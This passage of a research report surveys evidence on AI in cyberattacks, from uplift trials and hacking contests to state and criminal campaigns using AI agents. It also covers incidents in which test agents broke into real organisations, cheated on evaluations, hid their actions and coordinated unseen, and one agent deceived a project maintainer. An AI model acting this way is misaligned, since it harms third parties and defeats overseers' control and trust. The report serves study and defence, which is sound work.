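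Several differences between the trials could explain why Yu and colleagues found a larger effect than RAND did. Their participants had an agent that could run commands itself, while RAND's used chatbots. Their model was newer and refused less often. Their scoring also gave credit for partial progress, so a participant could show a gain without completing an attack. Neither trial can separate the effects of these differences.

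### Contests between agents and people

A contest between agents and people measures substitution, meaning whether an agent can do a professional's job. Measuring uplift, or how much an agent improves a person's performance, would require a different experiment that compares people working with and without the agent.

The most realistic contest took place on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities. They also tested several existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built at Stanford and two partner organisations. They compared ten hours of work and gave higher scores for vulnerabilities that were more severe or technically difficult.

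One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It scored 95.2 points to the winner's 111.4, and 9 of its 11 reported vulnerabilities were valid. A version that relied entirely on GPT-5 came seventh. GPT-5 beat only two professionals when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none in another existing scaffold, so the software around the model made a large difference.

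The version of ARTEMIS that placed second, outperforming most professionals, cost $59 an hour at 2025 prices, about the same as the $60 Lin and colleagues give for a professional. They compare that $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, which was the cost of the version that placed seventh.

The test was easier than a real attack would be, because university staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and Lin and colleagues had too few entrants to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

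The agents and the professionals also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that human participants gave up on because their browsers couldn't load its page. A professional working with ARTEMIS might have found both flaws, but the contest didn't test this.

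In capture-the-flag competitions, AI agents face more opponents. The research organisation Palisade entered GPT-5 in three of them (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). GPT-5 finished 25th in ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest events, and was in the top three for a third of the competition. The organisers had written new challenges, so the model could not have memorised the answers. People gave it the tasks and sometimes sent back error messages so that it could fix its mistakes.

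Palisade's claim that GPT-5 beat 93% of humans refers to teams, not individuals. GPT-5 finished ahead of 343 of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. Some of those teams may also have used AI, since Palisade observed at least a quarter of participants doing so at another event.

GPT-5 took 35 minutes on one cryptography challenge. The fastest team took 25 minutes, and the median team that solved it took almost six hours. But the teams' times were counted from when the organisers published the challenge, so a team might have spent much of its recorded time on other tasks.

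An AI model's ranking in a hacking competition depends on who else enters. Anthropic reported that Claude placed 297th out of 10,460 teams, in the top 3%, in a 2025 competition aimed at high-school students. Later that month, it placed sixth out of nine in a contest where college teams defended systems against human attackers.

### Why experts may gain little from a strong agent

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, without human help, on the two programs that Basque and colleagues had used. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both programs about as well as the ten best human participants had. The models took around 11 minutes per program, while the best participants took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. Some of those participants may have had AI help, since every participant had it for one of the two programs.

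In the same two programs, experts thus got little uplift, while autonomous agents did expert-level work. This is partly because the models had improved between the experiments. But both results could occur even with a single model, because experts have little room to improve on tasks they can already do.

Suppose an expert and an agent can each solve 90 of 100 tasks, while a novice can solve 10. If the agent fails at the same ten tasks as the expert, it adds nothing to the expert's success rate. Even a perfect agent could add only 10 percentage points. The novice could gain 80 points just by handing every task to the agent and accepting its answers. The agent might still help the expert attack more targets in a day, but a trial with one target per person cannot measure that.

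### How trials go out of date

A trial with people takes months to run and analyse, and models improve in the meantime. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and RAND published the results at the end of May 2026. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have become about four times as long by then.

Four weeks later, RAND published a retest of the same challenges using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. The whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

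RAND concluded that people without cyber expertise can now solve such challenges. That is plausible, but the retest included no novices, and the novices in the biology study often did worse than the models they were using. One agent also benefited from progress that a different model had left on a target, so not every attempt started from scratch.

Retests like this are easy enough to repeat whenever a new model appears. If an agent can solve a challenge that people failed with help from older AI, the earlier trial no longer shows that the challenge is beyond novices. Measuring the new model's uplift would still require new participants and probably harder tasks.

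## Attacks by people using AI

Records of real attacks are more up to date than trials with volunteers, but they have no comparison group. Most come from AI companies and security firms, which see only part of what attackers do.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built software that ran Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

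Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of activity that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, several per second. It found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, moved through networks and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and which data to take.

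In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its work and approving the attack. In another, the agent worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. People contributed between about 1% and 14% of the total time in each example.

If the AI does a share a of the work, and people's time is the only limit, the same people can run this many times as many attacks:

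Multiple = 1 / (1 − a)

- With a = 80%, the multiple is 5.
- With a = 90%, it is 10.
- With a = 99%, it is 100.

The result for 90% fits an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the work would have taken about ten people without AI. By the same formula, the remaining human decisions limit how many attacks the group can run. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% would save little of the total work, but it would let the group run ten times as many attacks.

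Anthropic's percentage seems to leave out the preparation. Klein said that people built the software around Claude and that this was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The agent also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work. So the operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

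### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and digital fingerprints of files, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. He added that the attackers used ordinary tools that existing defences could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research laboratories. That would have helped those defenders, but nobody else could verify the account.

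Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done just as well. Without that information, which indicators would not supply, the campaign is evidence of autonomy but provides little evidence about uplift.

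Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

The link to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed.

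These critics disputed how new the campaign was and how much Anthropic had proved, but none showed that it didn't happen. Other companies have also caught state hackers using their models. Google saw groups from China, Iran and North Korea misuse its Gemini assistant, and a Russian group used malware that queried an open model during attacks on Ukrainian targets, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount. In most of these cases the AI helped with particular tasks but did not run the operation, so the cases support Anthropic's claim of misuse better than its claim of autonomy.

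### A Russian espionage operation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar arrangements among criminals, activists and other states, in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly ministries, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic tentatively connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established hacking group.

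The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if one did, altered the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forced the attackers to build new ones. Anthropic says automatic rebuilding could, "at least in theory", remove most of that delay.

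Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of the work the AI did. It says the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows, but also that the AI moved through some networks under the operator's direction. The group copied email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

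Microsoft described one of the group's methods in July, two months before Anthropic published its account. That makes the intrusions more credible, but it doesn't confirm what the AI contributed.

### Data theft and extortion

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay.

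Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let whoever holds them into an account without a password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. Criminals in these cases often gave the AI a general goal and let it work out the details, and sometimes they didn't understand the victim's systems themselves.

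ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before it had capable agents, so it would be wrong to attribute all the losses to AI. Anthropic tries to estimate the difference AI made, which it calls uplift, by asking how AI changed an attacker's speed, scale and depth. Without a comparison group, this is only an analyst's estimate. Some details also come from the criminals, such as their claim that they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers.

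The affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys let them use AI for free under a legitimate customer's account. Requiring AI companies to check their customers' identities would not necessarily stop someone using a stolen key.

### Small groups that found new flaws

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that AI lets attackers exploit existing weaknesses on a larger scale but does not yet get them into well-maintained systems. Two of the cases Anthropic published the following month weaken the claim about well-maintained systems.

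The first involved a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations and kept agents searching for vulnerabilities while the operators were away. In one month the agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices. The group built working exploits and tried them against devices belonging to several governments, but Anthropic does not report that those attempts succeeded. The group's confirmed thefts included students' personal data from an education company.

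In the second case, one French-speaking activist used Claude to find a way into sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which contained people's political opinions.

These attacks are still exceptions. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions, for example, began with stolen logins, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that basic security failings account for most successful intrusions. But the activist and the students were using Anthropic's less capable models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models, which have stronger safeguards. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what a malicious person could do with unrestricted access to the strongest systems.

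### The campaign against Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Financial Times published the first report of an AI-run attack on Taiwan's government. It relied on research by Dream, an Israeli security company, which described the attack in a blog post the same day without naming the country. Tom's Hardware also reported that day that the attackers ran up to eight agents at once for four days in early July. They compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation.

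Dream's account alone would be weak evidence. The company sells cyber defences, and AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that it declined to share the files with Reuters. But the next day Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas hackers had attacked government agencies in July with the help of AI agents. The ministry named OpenClaw, one of the two open-source agent programs that Dream had identified, but did not mention China. The attack is therefore well supported, though the number of stolen records still comes only from Dream.

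Accounts differ on how autonomous the agents were. Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, while a Tom's Hardware headline called it "end-to-end autonomous". The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI assistance. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep pointed out that somebody still had to choose the target and set the objective. Dream also wrote that a system like this needs careful adjustment before it works.

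The agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Scanning a system does not involve breaking into it, so these organisations should count as victims only if evidence of a break-in emerges.

### Evidence that attackers left behind

Leaked records can show more about an attack than the victim's network does, because they may include the attacker's instructions to the AI. The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations to trace a group that compromised six government bodies in Mexico between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped at every stage, from breaking in to moving through the networks, and the group stole data from some of the victims. The conversations do not give a simple percentage for how much of the work the agent did.

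Trend Micro compared its own evidence with indicators of compromise published in another investigation of the Mexican attacks, and confirmed that both investigations concerned the same group. Beaumont wanted this kind of check for the 2025 espionage campaign. It makes the Mexican case one of the better documented.

Researchers learned of two other operations through the attackers' own servers. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an exposed server that the security company CloudSEK found. The server held stolen government documents and records of an open-source agent running mainly on DeepSeek models. The operator could direct the agent from a phone. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected data and erased traces of the intrusion.

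The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers used in a campaign that had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The attackers used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits and plan their next steps. An attacker who can switch between models loses less when one company closes an account.

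The evidence for a more recent case is thinner. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Officials were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had entered an unclassified system used by the CIA and other spy agencies (Inquisitr, *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI*, 2026). They were less sure that the hackers had used Artex, but thought they probably had.

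Finding the AI hacking tool Artex on a government network would not identify the attacker. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition remain in use, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

### What attack statistics can show

Individual cases show that people attack real organisations with AI agents. If AI were also causing many more successful attacks, national statistics might eventually reflect it. Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, reports that the number of "highly significant" incidents in Britain rose by 50% in the year covered by the NCSC's 2025 review. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to AsiaOne.

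Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, and both cover a period before most of the cases above. At 2.63 million a day, Taiwan would record about 10.5 million attacks in four days, so a campaign like the one Dream described could succeed without visibly changing the total. A count of severe incidents is more relevant to harm, but small counts can fluctuate by chance. If a hypothetical country had 30 severe incidents over two years and the underlying risk stayed the same, there would be about an 18% chance of 12 or fewer in the first year and 18 or more in the second.

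Four statistics come up most often in arguments about AI and attacks. Each could change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI:

| Statistic | How AI could change it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Attackers succeed more often or do more damage | Better detection, new reporting rules, international conflict |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploit | Attackers write exploits for more flaws | Researchers publish more flaws or watch more products |
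| Time from disclosure to exploitation | Attackers write exploits faster | Defenders notice the first attack sooner |
| Ransomware victims | Criminals attack more organisations at once | Police action, new gangs, changes in how many victims pay |

The number of exploited vulnerabilities is especially hard to interpret in 2026, because defenders have been using AI to find and publish more flaws. Emberson's count of serious vulnerabilities reached about 1,300 in June, compared with a previous monthly record of roughly 370. If attackers exploited a hypothetical 2% of published flaws, that increase would raise the number exploited from about 7 to 26 a month, even if the attackers had not become any more skilled.

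Time to exploitation has a different problem, because attackers have had little time to exploit recent flaws. A flaw published in October 2026 can appear in December's figures only if attackers exploited it within about two months. If they first exploit it the following April, it will lengthen the average later. The most recent average therefore looks short even if attackers are no faster. A fair comparison would count the flaws that attackers exploited within a fixed period, such as 60 days from publication.

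Ransomware figures depend on whether victims pay. Gangs commonly publish the names of organisations that refuse, so a list compiled from those announcements misses many that paid. The list grows when more victims refuse, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

A more convincing test would compare attacks that AI agents are good at with attacks that they are bad at, before and after a capable model becomes freely available. An increase only in the first group would suggest that AI was the cause, because better reporting or an international crisis should affect both. Even this test could miss an effect if defenders used the same model to fix their systems.

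### Why investigators struggle to identify AI

These comparisons are harder because investigators can't easily tell which attacks involved AI. A victim usually sees the commands and the stolen data, but not what produced the commands. The security company Volexity concluded in October 2025 that a China-linked group was using language models, but wrote that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence", as The Stack reports. Volexity relied on several signs together, including nonsensical decisions and the speed and variety of the campaigns.

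Some of those signs will become less useful as models improve, because a better agent makes fewer nonsensical decisions. Speed remains a clue, but ordinary automated tools are fast too, and an attacker can tell an agent to slow down. Unlike the victim, the AI company can read the attacker's requests, but it may not know whether a login worked or what the attacker did with stolen data outside the model. A full account of an attack often needs records from both the company and the victim.

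### Which attacks become public

AI companies see only their own users, as Anthropic acknowledged about the 2025 campaign, so they cannot watch someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Even on their own services, they learn only about the attackers they catch. Anthropic used automated safeguards and investigations to find the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Of those accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malicious software or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That percentage may be too high for attackers in general, because a request for malicious software is easier to flag than an innocent-looking question about a company.

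Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Highly automated campaigns may also be easier to catch because they send so many requests. Both effects would make published attacks more autonomous than the average attack.

Victims may want to finish their own investigations before commenting, as SC Media notes, and a company that has paid criminals may never want to discuss it. Skilled attackers try to leave little evidence. CloudSEK and Hunt.io found operations whose servers they could inspect, so their findings probably overrepresent careless attackers. A state that ran its own model on secure computers might never appear in such research.

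The firms that publish these cases can profit from alarm. Dream and other security companies sell protection against attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski say warnings about dangerous models are one way AI companies compete for attention while raising enormous sums. In its account of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic also recommended that security teams use AI, which it sells, for defence. But Anthropic was also admitting that criminals and spies had got past its safeguards, which reflects badly on its product.

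Silence and concealment make the number of known attacks too low, while selective publication can make the known ones look too autonomous. Researchers could estimate how many attacks they are missing by comparing independent lists, a method that biologists use to count animals. If one list has n1 attacks, another has n2 and m attacks appear on both, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (n1 × n2) / m

If an AI company knows of 30 attacks, security firms know of 20, and three attacks are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 3, or 200, although the two lists together contain only 47. The true number would probably be higher, because the most careful attackers are likely to be missing from both lists. The method works only if both sides share enough indicators to tell when two records describe the same attack, as Trend Micro could in Mexico.

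## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

Investigators can also wrongly conclude that someone ordered an attack. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an "attacker" whose AI model the company could not identify, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, and no person had told them to attack Hugging Face.

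### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking the exploit-writing test ExploitGym. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards, and it meant the agents to work in isolation from the internet and from one another. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives most of these dates:

- 8 July: agents in a new round of tests reached the internet.
- 11 July: agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator powers over several groups of machines.
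- 13 July: Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion, locked out the remaining agents.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 19 July: OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own research systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected this activity with the attack and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its role.

The agents obtained login details and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets its users download. OpenAI's attempts to isolate the agents failed, and its staff had investigated earlier warning signs but had not recognised how serious they were.

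Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards hindered the victim's investigation but not the attack, because the agents that broke in were running without them.

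About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### What outside investigators found

At OpenAI's invitation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate. They sent over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6%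 of them used the board.

The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours, some had worked out how to generate the hidden text that proves a solution, without exploiting their assigned flaws. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second AI model to check how they had obtained the text, so they began looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a checker, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

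One agent coordinated much of the work and sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such changes, all of them small tests.

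The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for ways to cheat. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read private files there, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Most of the 700 attackers were copies of the same model reading one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent. The incident is therefore closer to one case than to 700 as evidence of how often agents attack without orders.

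OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as seeking information about the scoring, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents or strengthen the group. Many agents were given several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

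OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems and how the behaviour arose in training. It also did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their only payment was free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

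They could not run the research model themselves. They had around 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their message counts are more reliable than their findings about motives, because they had a copy of the board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

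### Why the agents did it

Tasks that the agents could not solve were a major cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these probably have no legitimate solution. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An impossible task was not enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, at least 4,400 of them had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents used the board.

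Training had also rewarded cheating. OpenAI found that in an earlier training run, an agent assigned to rebuild a program without seeing the original had gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents became increasingly likely to probe systems they were not supposed to touch. These findings fit Csernatoni and Pawlak's explanation that training reinforces forbidden methods that work. To prove that explanation, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without the faulty rewards and compare the two.

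The research model's persistence gave it more time to try forbidden methods. Agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. On 20 July, before it disclosed the incident, OpenAI warned in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence helps a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

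Cooperation spread each discovery to the whole group. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to channels it had not approved. Suppose each of 1,200 agents working separately has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a way into a system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If the agents share what they find, that one success gives all of them a way in.

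### Whether the test conditions explain it

None of these causes involves malice. The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, but they did not do so by mistake. Many noted in their reasoning that the company was off limits. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical objections occasionally made a difference. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, saying it would be manipulative, and the agent that had suggested the plan accepted the veto. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none of those agents did.

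The test conditions made an attack more likely, because OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses in normal deployment (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while taking ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that its customers' models run with could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. But companies run agents in very large numbers. If, hypothetically, 1% of runs led to an attack without these protections, a 100-fold reduction would still leave 100 attacks per million runs.

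The task was also a hacking task, so Melanie Mitchell's objection that an AI system asked to hack will hack applies again. But OpenAI's agents had begun to misbehave two months earlier, during ordinary training, including on two tasks that did not involve hacking. In the first, on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open, so it tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. In the second, four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a message asking whether other agents had it.

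Fortune (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such incidents, describes the agents' assignment as web research. As with the gym booking, there was no malicious request for a filter to flag. The hacking test may explain why the July agents were so quick to think of breaking into another company, but it can't explain why agents with ordinary tasks also looked for ways around their restrictions.

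### A setup error shared by several companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Four of the runs affected the same company and count as one incident. In each case Anthropic had asked Claude to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which hosted the tests.

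Google's Gemini also broke into three companies during tests run by Irregular, as Willison recounts from a Wall Street Journal report. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of data at a company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but continued |
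| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased Claude research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Entered protected systems at three companies | Stopped each time, according to Google |

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, since its newest model was the one that stopped. But each Claude model faced a different scenario, and some scenarios may have contained clearer evidence that they were real. Mythos 5, for instance, wrote early on that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but then took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

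Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models. A spokesperson for Irregular said the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The cases from Anthropic, Google and Meta are therefore not separate evidence that models escape from well-sealed tests. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar (2026), of the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case more of a containment story than an attacker story and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. That description fits the Irregular cases, in which models used an internet connection that should not have been there, but it leaves out an important fact about the Hugging Face case, which is that many agents knew that what they were doing was forbidden.

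These incidents also show how much affected organisations and the public rely on AI developers to disclose intrusions. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed Claude's intrusions. Google learned of Gemini's intrusions in July but made them public only in September, after the newspaper asked. It had decided they did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time.

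### Deception in AISI's test

In its late July test, AISI gave the models internet access deliberately, not through a setup error. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Because the runs were few and used tasks that AISI had designed, these percentages do not indicate how often the models would behave this way elsewhere.

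In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led them to believe no permitted solution existed. But the misconduct also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI is not certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

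Some unwanted behaviour by agents involves no break-in. Willison quotes an October New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them. Filling in a form takes no hacking skill, so a cyber test would not measure this risk.

### Pauses and tighter controls

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. On 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used models from the same family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The company had already suspended internal access to a long-running model after that model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

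OpenAI went further in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while the company tested smaller ones. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work.

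An hour would have been fast enough in July, since the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the monitoring depends partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and Fortune notes research showing that this text does not always reflect the model's real aims. The July agents wrote openly about cheating, and the monitoring would be less useful against agents that did not.

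The new controls did not prevent another lapse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) discloses that a research model gained limited internet access in September. It also says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now trains them without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic also paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The Hugging Face attack prompted the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

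Better training may also reduce the behaviour. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, meaning an isolated environment with gaps that a model could use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
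|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

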